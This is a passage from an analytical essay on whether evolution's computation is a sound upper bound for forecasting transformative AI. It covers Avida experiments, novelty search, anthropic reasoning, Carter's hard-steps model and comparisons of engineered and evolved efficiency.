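| The environment sets a problem before any organism has it | Levins and Lewontin deny it | Treat survival as a problem for organisms, but one that changes as they evolve |
| Selection is cumulative and can build complex organs | Jacob, Gould and Lewontin and Levins and Lewontin grant it; Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini deny that selection explains the organs | Affirm it |
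| Organisms have complex parts that work together | All grant it | Affirm it |

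## Was evolution searching for intelligence?

Even biologists who dislike comparing natural selection to an engineer mostly accept that it can build an eye. The evolution anchor goes further and treats 10^41 FLOP as the computation used by a search that found human intelligence. A search normally has a target and a set of options, but evolution was not looking for intelligence, and nobody knows what set of brain designs was available to it. The lack of a target mostly changes the size of the estimate. The unknown set of designs is a more serious problem because it makes it doubtful that 10^41 FLOP would be enough.

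### Intelligence only where it paid

Selection favours a better brain only if its owner leaves more offspring as a result, and brains need a lot of energy. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) gives the usual figures for humans, whose brains make up about 2% of body mass and use about 20% of the body's energy at rest. In a stable and predictable environment, an animal may do better to use that energy for growth or for its young. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years without anything like general intelligence, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion.

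Klotz uses these cases to question whether general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run. The comparison is a little unfair to humans, because it compares one species, about 300,000 years old, with whole groups of related species. Selection also depends on which individuals reproduce now, whatever happens to their lineage later. Klotz cites a finding that bird species with relatively large brains have lower death rates in the wild, so the benefits of a bigger brain sometimes outweigh its drawbacks. But the crabs and the cyanobacteria are good evidence that living things face no general pressure to become more intelligent.

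Shulman and Bostrom conclude that an engineer who wanted intelligence could find it with much less computation. They list several ways in which natural selection is inefficient for this purpose:

- Intelligence uses energy and slows maturation, and these costs can outweigh the benefits of smarter behaviour.
- In very dangerous environments, animals tend to die before a greater ability to learn has paid off.
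- Where selection for intelligence is weak, each improvement spreads slowly, which delays later improvements that build on it.
- Populations get stuck at local optima, where every small change makes things worse. A person could notice this and make the search more exploratory, or set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests.
- Much of selection acts on traits that have nothing to do with intelligence, as in the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
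- Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring, and selection makes no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations.

The last point is probably too strong, given Watson and Szathmáry's argument that past selection affects which variations a lineage tends to produce. The rest are plausible but very hard to quantify, which is why Shulman and Bostrom could not choose between 5, 10 and 25 orders of magnitude.

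Applying those savings to Cotra's total leaves 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. The K computer could perform 10^16 FLOP in one second, and training PaLM took over a hundred million times as much, so a saving of 25 orders of magnitude is hard to believe for Cotra's figure. It is easier to believe for Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed simulation of neurons, where it would leave about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. They thought the argument from evolutionary algorithms might need savings of up to 30 orders of magnitude to work.

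All of these savings depend on the assumption that selection for other things contributed little to intelligence, which may be wrong. Lungs began as pouches in the gullets of fish, so a breeder who kept only fish with lungs would have found none to breed. Some of the traits that look like a waste of selection may likewise have been steps toward intelligence.

### An experiment with stepping stones

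*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) studied stepping stones using Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, sometimes with mutations, and compete for processing time. Each run started with 3,600 copies of one program, which was 50 instructions long and could only copy itself.

A program got extra processing time, and so reproduced faster, if it could perform any of nine logical functions on 32-bit strings. The hardest, EQU ("equals"), compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The programs' only built-in logical operation was nand, so they had to construct every function from it. A function that required at least *n* nand operations multiplied the program's speed by 2^*n*. The simplest functions therefore doubled its speed, while EQU, which requires five, multiplied it by 32.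 The shortest program the researchers could write to perform EQU had 19 instructions.

The researchers then varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions that earned extra processing time | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tried more programs, an average of about 21 million different ones each, compared with 12 million in the populations rewarded for everything. Fifty failures out of fifty are compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%, but the difference between the two groups is far too large to be chance.

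No particular simpler function was essential for evolving EQU. The researchers tried all 36 ways of leaving out one or two of these functions, and in each case at least one population still evolved EQU.

The route to EQU was also indirect. In the population that the researchers studied most closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps of mutation, 18 of which had made the program less fit. The step just before EQU had destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, it depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier, which a programmer who rejected every change that lowered fitness would have discarded.

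Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that could be built from simpler useful ones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That defends the theory well but helps a forecaster less, because the researchers could grade the rewards by knowing what EQU was made of, and nobody has a similar list of components for human intelligence. The experiment supports Shulman and Bostrom's idea of gradually harder tests. It also suggests that the series can have gaps, but that rewarding only the finished product could fail completely.

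### Useful parasites

A later Avida experiment challenges one item on Shulman and Bostrom's list. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) removed the larger rewards for harder functions and added parasites to half the populations. A parasite could infect a host only if the two performed at least one function in common, and it then took 80% of the host's processing time. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

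Hosts could escape infection by switching to a function that the parasites did not perform. Each parasite evolved to perform four or five functions, including ones that its earlier hosts had used, so returning to an old function usually didn't help a host. Hosts had to find new functions, which tended to be harder. When the researchers kept only one mutant each round, which removed the variety of parasites, the hosts became no more complex than hosts that had never encountered a parasite.

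So selection spent on fighting parasites need not be wasted. But Avida's parasites infected hosts through the same functions that the researchers used to measure complexity, so hosts could escape by performing harder computations. Animals fight infections mostly with their immune systems, and it isn't clear that selection for better immunity would do much for their brains.

### Searching without an objective

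The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Ken Stanley argue that an ambitious objective can mislead a search. In a 2011 experiment, they evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze whose dead ends came close to the exit. When they selected robots for getting near the exit, 3 of 40 runs solved the maze. When they ignored the exit and selected robots for ending up somewhere new, 39 of 40 did. The maze's outer wall helped by limiting the number of new places to visit. When Lehman and Stanley opened it so that robots could leave, selecting for novelty lost most of its advantage.

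Stanley's other favourite example is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. One visitor bred a car from a picture that looked like an alien's face, whose eyes became the wheels. Nobody looking for a car would have chosen the face. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaces the human visitors with AI models that can interpret images. In preliminary runs without a fixed stopping point, the models tended to publish one slight variation after another, even when the researchers had warned them not to. So Picbreeder may have succeeded partly because of people's judgement of what was interesting.

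Natural selection doesn't reward novelty either, and Stanley's evolving mazes became more varied without such a reward. At the workshop that Millhouse and colleagues describe, one participant doubted that this variety would last. Stanley accepted that simple environments are a major limitation, because mazes can become more elaborate but can't become anything other than mazes.

Recent systems combine an explicit target with stepping stones, odd variants that are kept because they might be useful later. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), an AI agent that writes software repeatedly modifies its own code, and the researchers score each version on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions, and a new version can descend from any of them. When the researchers removed the archive, so that each version had to build on the latest one, the system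 made very little progress. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a major line of research that puts language models inside evolutionary loops and uses automated evaluators to guide the search.

How much of evolution was waste and how much was stepping stones matters little to someone who uses 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound, since a full rerun would include both. But the split matters a great deal to a forecaster who subtracts ten orders of magnitude for waste, because evolution never ran that shorter search and so can't be cited as proof that it works.

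### A space nobody can describe

A rerun of evolution also needs a space of possible designs. The programmer has to decide what a candidate brain consists of and which changes mutation can make to it. In animals, mutation changes DNA, which affects how a brain grows but contains no list of its neurons. In *A review of the bio anchors report*, Jennifer Lin objects that nobody knows how to specify a space of architectures that contains a general intelligence and is practical to search.

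A reader who replied to Lin's post restates this as a dilemma. If the search space is too small, it may leave out whatever makes the brain work. If it is too large, the search may never find a working design, even with 10^44 FLOP.

Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, describes a similar trade-off. At one extreme, a programmer sets up something like artificial chemistry and waits for self-copying things to appear. This builds in few assumptions that could be wrong, but it wastes a lot of computation on uninteresting behaviour. At the other extreme is ordinary machine learning, where people choose almost everything in advance. Hannun suggests that a good compromise might be to start from a digital equivalent of the first large multicellular organisms, which are simple enough to understand and come after some of evolution's slowest steps. He bases this partly on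 a curve of life's complexity at each stage, which he drew from his own judgement.

A search can succeed even in a large space. There are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible Avida programs of 50 instructions, yet a typical successful population found EQU after trying around ten million, because many paths led to it. The size of the space also wasn't fixed, since the first programs to perform EQU had anywhere from 49 to 356 instructions. But the researchers had supplied nand, from which a program can build every other logical function, and someone trying to evolve a mind doesn't know what the equivalent of nand would be.

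Ahuja and Schmidt record that Lin's objection raises Cotra's estimate by an unquantified amount. This effect can't really be added to the total the way the computation needed for an environment can, because if the search space leaves out every workable design, no amount of computation will find one. The objection therefore casts doubt on the upper bound as well as the best estimate.

How seriously to take this possibility is partly a matter of judgement. The reader who replied to Lin thought that Lin gave it about a 50% chance and Cotra 10%, and that even 5% was generous given the history of AI and what we know about the brain. A forecaster can correctly answer that engineers don't need evolution's space, because any space containing a workable design will do. But the evidence that they have found such a space has to come from progress in AI, not from evolution.

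### The engine block and the coconut

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make the much stronger claim that nobody could ever specify the space, because organisms keep finding possibilities that no one can list in advance. They call these possibilities affordances, meaning opportunities or obstacles that bear on an agent's goals.

Their main example is an engine block. It is made to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor or as a paperweight, and one can crack a coconut on its corner. Knowing that it makes a good paperweight doesn't tell anyone that it will open coconuts. The argument runs roughly as follows:

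1. A general intelligence must be able to find and use new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only work out the consequences of the objects, properties and rules it starts with.
4. So an algorithm cannot find a new affordance.
5. So no algorithm can be a general intelligence, and no computer simulation of evolution can be truly open-ended.

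The argument also relies on a view of agents in which an organism constantly rebuilds the parts that keep it alive, so some things are good for it and others are bad. Roli and colleagues say that an algorithm cannot want anything, so it cannot tell what is relevant. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, again argues that living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves.

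If the argument is sound, neither 10^41 nor 10^60 FLOP is an upper bound. Evolution would still be proof that physical processes can produce intelligence, but not that a computer can. Roli and colleagues apply the argument to Avida, saying that its programs can exploit a "new" source of food only because the researchers had already made it a possible one.

The argument's weakest step is from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find them". A program can find things that nobody has listed. Nobody could write down every theorem that follows from a given set of arithmetic axioms, yet a short program can generate them one after another for as long as it runs. Similarly, if a simulation of solid objects represents weight, shape and breaking strength well enough, a coconut will crack on the engine block even if the programmer never thought of that use. In 2019, OpenAI trained simulated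 players at hide-and-seek, and some learned to ride on boxes to get over walls, which their designers had not planned.

Roli and colleagues anticipate this kind of example and reply that a machine can surprise people even though everything it does follows from its starting rules. Riding on boxes was implicit in the simulation in that sense, but cracking coconuts may be implicit in the laws of physics in the same way. If a computer can simulate those laws closely enough, it can also reproduce an organism's discoveries. Roli and colleagues deny that a computer could reproduce everything organisms do, but the engine block example doesn't show that they are right.

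They also imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block to use as a tool. It might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but how would it know that this matters and that the block's ability to move left does not? If success takes several steps and none of them brings a reward, the robot can only rely on luck. This difficulty is real, and is probably why the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU failed. But natural selection has the same difficulty, since nothing marks a mutation as useful for later. Roli and colleagues think that organisms overcome it through their own agency, and that even bacteria have some. They need independent evidence for this, because it is the ability they deny to machines.

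Other replies concern learning. Roli and colleagues write that an AI system's actions do not come from the history of its internal organisation. In an online discussion, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, one participant answers that a language model's weights are exactly such a history, learned in training. This answer works if "history" just means memory, but Roli and colleagues also have self-maintenance in mind, which a language model lacks. They think self-maintenance matters because a thing that maintains itself has needs. Yet their robot already has a goal, given to it by a person, and they don't show why such a goal couldn't make the hardness of an engine block relevant.

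*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) accepts that nothing is open-ended in an absolute sense. It aims for agents that set their own tasks and whose behaviour appears unbounded, even though their software is bounded. Roli and colleagues would probably regard this as an imitation of agency. They take seriously the objection that observation might never distinguish a sophisticated imitation from real agency, and reply that their account explains more about living things. Even if it does, Cotra defines transformative AI by its effect on the world, and a good enough imitation would have the same effect.

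Roli and colleagues are more convincing when they say that simulations of evolution have tended to stop at some level of complexity. Stanley's explanation, that the simulated environments are too poor, would account for this without any limit on algorithms. Roli and colleagues also compare their conclusion to Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system of arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, but they accept that such exceptions are very rare in practice and that people can always extend a model to cover a behaviour it missed. This makes their conclusion about general intelligence look too strong. An engineer who wants to evolve a human-level mind only needs a search space that contains at least one such mind, even if it leaves out other things life might do. Lin doubts whether anyone can describe even that space, which is a more modest objection but harder to answer.

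## Would evolution produce human-level intelligence again?

Even if a programmer had a faithful copy of the early Earth, every brain design that evolution could have reached, and enough computation to run it all to the present day, nothing as clever as a person might appear. Evolution's success in the one case we know of is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only ask whether it would succeed again on a planet where it already has.

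Even in Shulman and Bostrom's hard case, where only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced it there. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

The bias affects intelligence but not most other traits. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* Bats and dolphins find objects by their echoes, and humans could presumably have evolved without them. So if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to see it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine someone who considers two theories equally likely, one in which 1% of planets like ours have echolocating animals and one in which all of them do. Finding such animals on Earth makes the second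 theory 100 times as likely as the first. Doing the same calculation for intelligence requires first deciding what to infer from our own existence.

### Ten rooms or a thousand

Philosophers disagree about that inference, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. He puts each person in a separate room, numbered from 1 upward. You know all this, then learn that your room number is 10 or lower, and you have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

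Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if they were randomly sampled from their reference class, the group of observers they count themselves as belonging to. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because the size of the group makes no difference. But everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, compared with only 1% of people if it landed tails. Learning that you are in one of those rooms therefore favours heads by 100 to 1, which gives heads a probability of 100/101.

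Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you should also treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails produces a hundred times as many people, so you begin by favouring tails by 100 to 1. Your room number favours heads by the same factor, so the two cancel out.

| | SSA alone | SSA with SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you see your room number | Even odds | 100 to 1 for tails |
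| After you find it is between 1 and 10 | 100 to 1 for heads | Even odds |

SSA and SIA lead to very different conclusions about evolution. If the reference class is all evolved beings of human-level intelligence, every member comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, however rare such planets are. Under SSA, the fact that we evolved is therefore no evidence of how hard it was. Under SIA, it is strong evidence that it was easy, because easy evolution would produce about 10^1000 times as many observers like us as the hard case, in which the chance of success is one in 10^1000. Even if all the other evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted SIA would still favour the easy case by 10^976 to 1.

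Shulman gives an example that makes the self-indication assumption (SIA) seem like common sense. A radio station tosses a coin, then calls one random number from the phone directory if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails more likely. Nobody disputes this, because you could have observed your phone not ringing. People disagree about whether your existence is evidence in the same way, since you could not have observed your own nonexistence.

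Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like them must become certain that they live in one. If computer simulations of people could be conscious, and enough of them could exist, SIA users should also lean towards believing that they are simulations. Shulman and Bostrom accept that it may seem objectionable to reach such strong conclusions almost without looking at the evidence.

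Even SIA does not favour the fastest possible evolution. Under SIA, the only observers that count are those who see what we see, including a planet 4.5 billion years old and no sign of aliens. If intelligence usually evolved early, there would be fewer late arrivals like us. Shulman and Bostrom think SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not hundreds of orders of magnitude rarer.

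People who accept the self-indication assumption (SIA) hardly need fossil evidence to judge whether evolution would produce human-level intelligence again. Those who accept only the self-sampling assumption (SSA) do need it, and they have to find facts about evolution that our existence alone did not guarantee we would observe.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait, provides some facts that our own existence does not guarantee. If human intelligence required some innovation, we are certain to find it among our ancestors, but it may not have evolved again in other lineages.

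Shulman and Bostrom give three main examples:

| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, deceiving rivals to protect stored food |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, recognising themselves in a mirror |

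A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. The octopus is the strongest example because the ancestor it shares with us was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Learning, memory and tool use then evolved separately in several lineages, so it is hard to believe that getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's took extraordinary luck.

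The evidence has gaps. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom write that nervous systems evolved only once, so neurons could have been a fluke. Some zoologists now think that comb jellies evolved neurons separately, which would make a fluke less likely. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made its nervous system unusually easy to extend. Eyes show that repeated evolution can depend on an inherited feature. They evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

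No octopus or crow has reached human-level intelligence. Their brains may work in a way that cannot be scaled up, just as a chess program that beats every human cannot easily be adapted to other tasks. The lack of a second human-level species may not be evidence that the step from animal to human intelligence is hard, because humans may have prevented one from evolving. Humans have wiped out many species and taken over the role of dominant tool-user, and the other species on the human branch, such as the Neanderthals, are all extinct. If the first technological species normally prevents a second, nearly every civilisation will find itself alone on its planet, whether that step was easy or hard.

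A shared environment is a further problem. If birds and mammals could evolve large brains only after an asteroid killed most of the dinosaurs, then crows, elephants and people all benefited from the same luck.

Shulman concludes that either human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, there is a very difficult step between crows and people, or their common ancestor had an exceptionally good design.

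### Carter's hard steps

The timing of our arrival is another kind of evidence, from which the physicist Brandon Carter concluded in 1983 that intelligence typically takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. The Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce people, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion more. Nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution with the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if intelligence typically took about as long to evolve as a planet stays habitable. It probably takes either much less time or much more. If it took much less, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it takes much more, most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late, as it did on Earth.

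Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, divides our evolutionary history into essential steps and calls a step hard if it would usually take longer than the time available. He compares this to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws but has only about a one in four chance with a dozen.

The economist Robin Hanson explained the consequences with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear only about the people who succeed. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In a typical success, the two easiest locks take 0.005 and 0.09 hours, and the other three take 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32. The three hard locks take similar times in successful runs, and if one of them took a million years on average, it would still take about a quarter of an hour in those runs.

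A very unlikely event has almost the same small chance of occurring in each minute of an hour. If we learn that it occurred within the hour, every minute is about equally likely to have been the one. If several such events occur in sequence within the hour, the gaps between them are equal on average, and so is the gap between the last event and the end of the hour.

The same reasoning gives a formula. The chance of completing one hard step by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*, so the chance of completing *n* of them is proportional to *t*^*n*. Among planets that succeed before a deadline *T*, the share that have succeeded by time *t* is therefore

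(*t*/*T*)^*n*

With 4.5 billion years gone, 1.1 billion left and seven hard steps, about a fifth of the planets that complete all of them would do so as early as Earth did ((4.5/5.6)^7 ≈ 0.22). The table shows how quickly this share falls with more steps.

| Hard steps | Share of successful planets at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 12 | 7% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 3 in 10 billion |

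Carter first thought there were one or two hard steps, because he assumed the Earth would stay habitable for another five billion years. Because only about one billion are left, he now prefers five steps, or six if life began on Mars. The fossil record fits this reasonably well. Researchers most often propose the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans as the hard steps, and these are on average about 0.8 billion years apart.

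Evolution probably did not need hundreds of separate unlikely steps, but the model can't be used to estimate how unlikely any one step was. A step that takes 50 billion years on average leaves the same evidence as one that takes 10^100 years.

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) use Carter's argument to estimate statistically how long each of four steps (life, complex cells, sex and intelligence) would take on a typical planet. They first give equal weight to every order of magnitude between a few minutes, the time a bacterium needs to divide, and some very large limit. They then update on when the steps occurred on Earth, allowing for the fact that we could only have observed a success. They conclude that the typical times probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

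The words "by many orders of magnitude" depend heavily on that upper limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues prove that the dates fit arbitrarily long waits about as well as moderately long ones, so they can't rule out any large value that the starting assumptions allow. If the limit for a single step is 10^10 billion years, about half of the probability beyond the Earth's lifetime lies above 10^5 billion years. If the limit is 10^100 billion years, about half lies above 10^50 billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to choose an upper limit without controversy. They defend large ones by pointing out that a step might need many rare events to coincide, and that if it needs *N* yes-or-no features all to be right by chance, the probability falls as 2^−*N*.

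They also list what would overturn their conclusion, including another explanation for why the transitions took so long. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) offer one in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, where they argue that the Earth's environment had to change first. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen. The air has reliably contained that much only for about the last 400 million years, after 91% of the Earth's history had passed. Fire needs even more oxygen, so no species could have built an industry based on burning fuel much earlier.

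Mills and colleagues also doubt that a step must be improbable just because it happened only once. The first lineage to make it may have taken all the available food and space, or changed the planet so that no other lineage could repeat it. Life could not begin today as it first did, for instance, because photosynthesis has filled the air with oxygen. Other lineages may also have made the same step and died out without trace. Biologists long believed that complex cells had gained photosynthesis by capturing a bacterium only once, over a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know of them.

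Carter had already considered oxygen and replied that, because living things produced it, a hard biological step may have caused the delay. Mills and colleagues think that high oxygen would probably have followed eventually once photosynthesis had evolved, but they accept that an improbable rise in oxygen would itself be a kind of hard step. Their explanation also doesn't fully remove Carter's coincidence, since it isn't obvious why oxygen should take about as long to build up as the Sun takes to overheat the planet, though this coincidence is not very large. They say they have produced a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but have not refuted it. The alternative is good enough that our late arrival is only weak evidence that our evolution required extreme luck.

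### Replaying the tape

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who wrote the spandrels paper with Lewontin, proposed a more direct test in *Wonderful Life* (1989), which was to rewind the tape of life to an early point, let it run again, and see whether the result looks similar. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues quote his view that "the chance becomes vanishingly small that anything like human intelligence" would appear.

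The biologist Ernst Mayr held a similar view because only one of some 50 billion species has evolved human intelligence. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that if there are enough routes to intelligence, the chance of taking one of them can be high even though each is very unlikely. Gould's argument is strongest against the return of *Homo sapiens*, but a forecaster needs only something equally capable, even if its body is very different from ours.

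Richard Lenski, who also led the first Avida experiment, has tested how repeatable evolution is in bacteria. In 1988 he started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same strain. Each day the researchers move 1% of every population into a fresh flask containing a little glucose, and they regularly freeze samples that they can later revive. The twelve populations evolved alike in many respects. All of them came to grow faster than their ancestor, and their cells became larger.

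The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. None of the populations evolved the ability to eat it until around generation 31,500, when one did and its numbers rose sharply.

In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli*, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) tested whether that population had a single, extremely rare mutation or whether its earlier history had made an ordinary mutation useful. They revived frozen samples from different points in the population's past and let them evolve again. They found no citrate-eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations were significantly more likely to evolve the ability again. Evidently, some change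 by generation 20,000 had made the ability more likely to evolve, although that change did not itself allow the bacteria to eat citrate.

This supports Gould, since the outcome depended on a historical accident that eleven other populations had not shared. But although the ability was rare in Lenski's flasks, a later experiment suggests that it evolves readily when researchers select for it directly. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues reported that they had obtained citrate-eating *E. coli* 46 separate times, in some cases within about a dozen generations, by leaving the bacteria for longer with little but citrate to live on.

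A programmer could change the conditions of a simulated Earth in the same way, which is a reason to expect a higher success rate than nature's. However, stronger selection for the end product does not always help, since the Avida populations rewarded only for the final function never evolved it. Eating citrate is a small change for a bacterium that already has most of the necessary machinery, so it would be rash to use it to estimate the odds of evolving a human brain.

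### How much to add for luck

If only one Earth in a million produces human-level intelligence, a programmer would have to run evolution about a million times to expect one success, which would raise the total from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil worries that the number of runs needed could be anything, because in an infinite universe even the most improbable event happens somewhere. That would make the estimate useless as an upper bound.

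One reply is that running a single simulated Earth for longer would overcome bad luck more efficiently than running many side by side, since a simulated Earth has no Sun to overheat it and keeps every step it has already completed. By Carter's formula, if success requires *n* hard steps, running for ten times as long multiplies the chance of success by about 10^*n*.

To estimate the luck involved, Erdil uses Hanson's model of "grabby" civilisations, which spread quickly through space and change whatever they reach. Hanson estimates that such civilisations start about a billion light years apart. A region that size contains some 10^20 planets, so Erdil takes the chance of success on each to be about 10^−20 in ten billion years. Raising that chance to roughly even odds would take 10^(20/*n*) times as long.

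| Hard steps | Extra orders of magnitude | Corrected total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10 | 10^51 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 2 | 10^43 |

Erdil uses ten steps and gets a correction factor of 100. Ahuja and Schmidt report his conclusion as a correction of zero to six orders of magnitude, which puts the total between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP. They give Hanson's estimate as about six hard steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. A correction of six orders of magnitude corresponds to three to four steps, near the bottom of that range.

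The zero comes from a different argument, which assumes that everything that matters for general intelligence evolved in roughly the last ten million years, after our ancestors separated from those of gorillas. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart, so ten million years looks far too short to contain one. In that case, the relevant part of evolution involved no special luck, and the estimate needs no correction. Erdil himself was unsure about this.

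His doubt is justified, because the timing makes two hard steps in so short a period unlikely but does not rule out one. With seven hard steps in 4.5 billion years, the chance that the last two fall within ten million years of each other is about 1%. But the last step could still have happened recently if, for 600 million years, many kinds of animal had been in a position to take it and none had. Shulman and Bostrom claim only that there has been at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

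A better argument for a small correction is that the 10^−20 covers everything from the origin of life onwards, while the 10^41 FLOP starts with the first neurons. A programmer who starts with neurons does not have to repeat any luck needed to produce cells or sexual reproduction. If most of the hard steps came before neurons, the correction should be much smaller.

The true figure could be higher than six orders of magnitude, though, because the formula assumes that all the steps are about equally hard. Suppose there are six steps, and five of them each have a one-in-ten chance of happening in the time available. For the chance of all six to be 10^−20, the remaining step must have a chance of 10^−15, and the simulation would have to run about 10^15 times as long to make that step likely. With six equally hard steps, it would need to run only about 2,000 times as long. As Hanson's locks show,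 we can't tell from the dates which of these cases is closer to the truth.

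## Are human methods at least as efficient as natural selection?

Even if a rerun of evolution would reliably produce a human-level mind, engineers might need far less computation than evolution used, or they might need more. The evolution anchor is a best estimate only if engineers' methods are as efficient as evolution. Cotra expects human architectures and optimisation algorithms to be "about as efficient as natural selection". Ahuja and Schmidt restate this as "at least as efficient", which would support an upper bound but not a best estimate.

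Cotra says she is committed only to a weaker claim. She thinks researchers with 2020 methods and unlimited training data could probably train a transformative model within a few years of trying, using somewhere between the computation of one human lifetime and that of all of evolution. That range covers 17 orders of magnitude.

She expects human methods to be roughly as efficient as natural selection because she sees considerations on both sides. Evolution's populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, since food and space determined their size. Luck also makes fitness a noisy signal, and engineers could write cleaner tests of the behaviour they want. But she expects some AI researchers to argue that they would need substantially more computation than evolution used. She disagrees, but thinks this anchor should give that possibility substantial weight.

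The assumption also applies only to the methods of 2020. As *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* notes, later progress in algorithms can cut the evolution requirement in Cotra's model to as little as 0.001% of its 2020 level, compared with 10% for the lifetime anchor. Her forecast therefore starts with human methods as efficient as natural selection but allows them to become up to 100,000 times more efficient.

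### Wings, leaves and chips

One way to check the assumption is to compare things that both engineers and evolution have produced. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) does this for flight, and the result depends on the measure. The two animals it considers, the monarch butterfly and the wandering albatross, travel farther per unit of energy than any of the machines. But when AI Impacts measured mass times distance per unit of energy, several aircraft did better than the butterfly, and the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone, was about a hundred times as efficient as the albatross, the better of the two animals on this measure.

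Solar power is similar. Panels turn a larger share of sunlight into useful energy than leaves do, but a fast-growing water plant can double its mass in about half a day. With five hours of full sun a day and electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, a solar farm that costs $1 per watt takes about 4,000 days to generate electricity worth its price.

Computer chips are still less energy-efficient than brains. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip widely used to train AI, can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s on 700 watts. By Cotra's figures, a human brain does the same on 20 watts, which makes it 35 times as efficient.

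These comparisons are a weak test of the equal-efficiency assumption, because they compare finished products and the assumption is about the search for them. A very efficient search can produce a clumsy product. Engineers got from the first powered aeroplane to the Zephyr in little more than a century, with a tiny fraction as many test flights as there were birds in the evolution of the albatross. Cotra uses a similar idea where it fits better, in estimating how large a transformative model will be. She supposes that it will run at about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the brain's rate, to allow for cruder architectures.

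### Mutation against gradient descent

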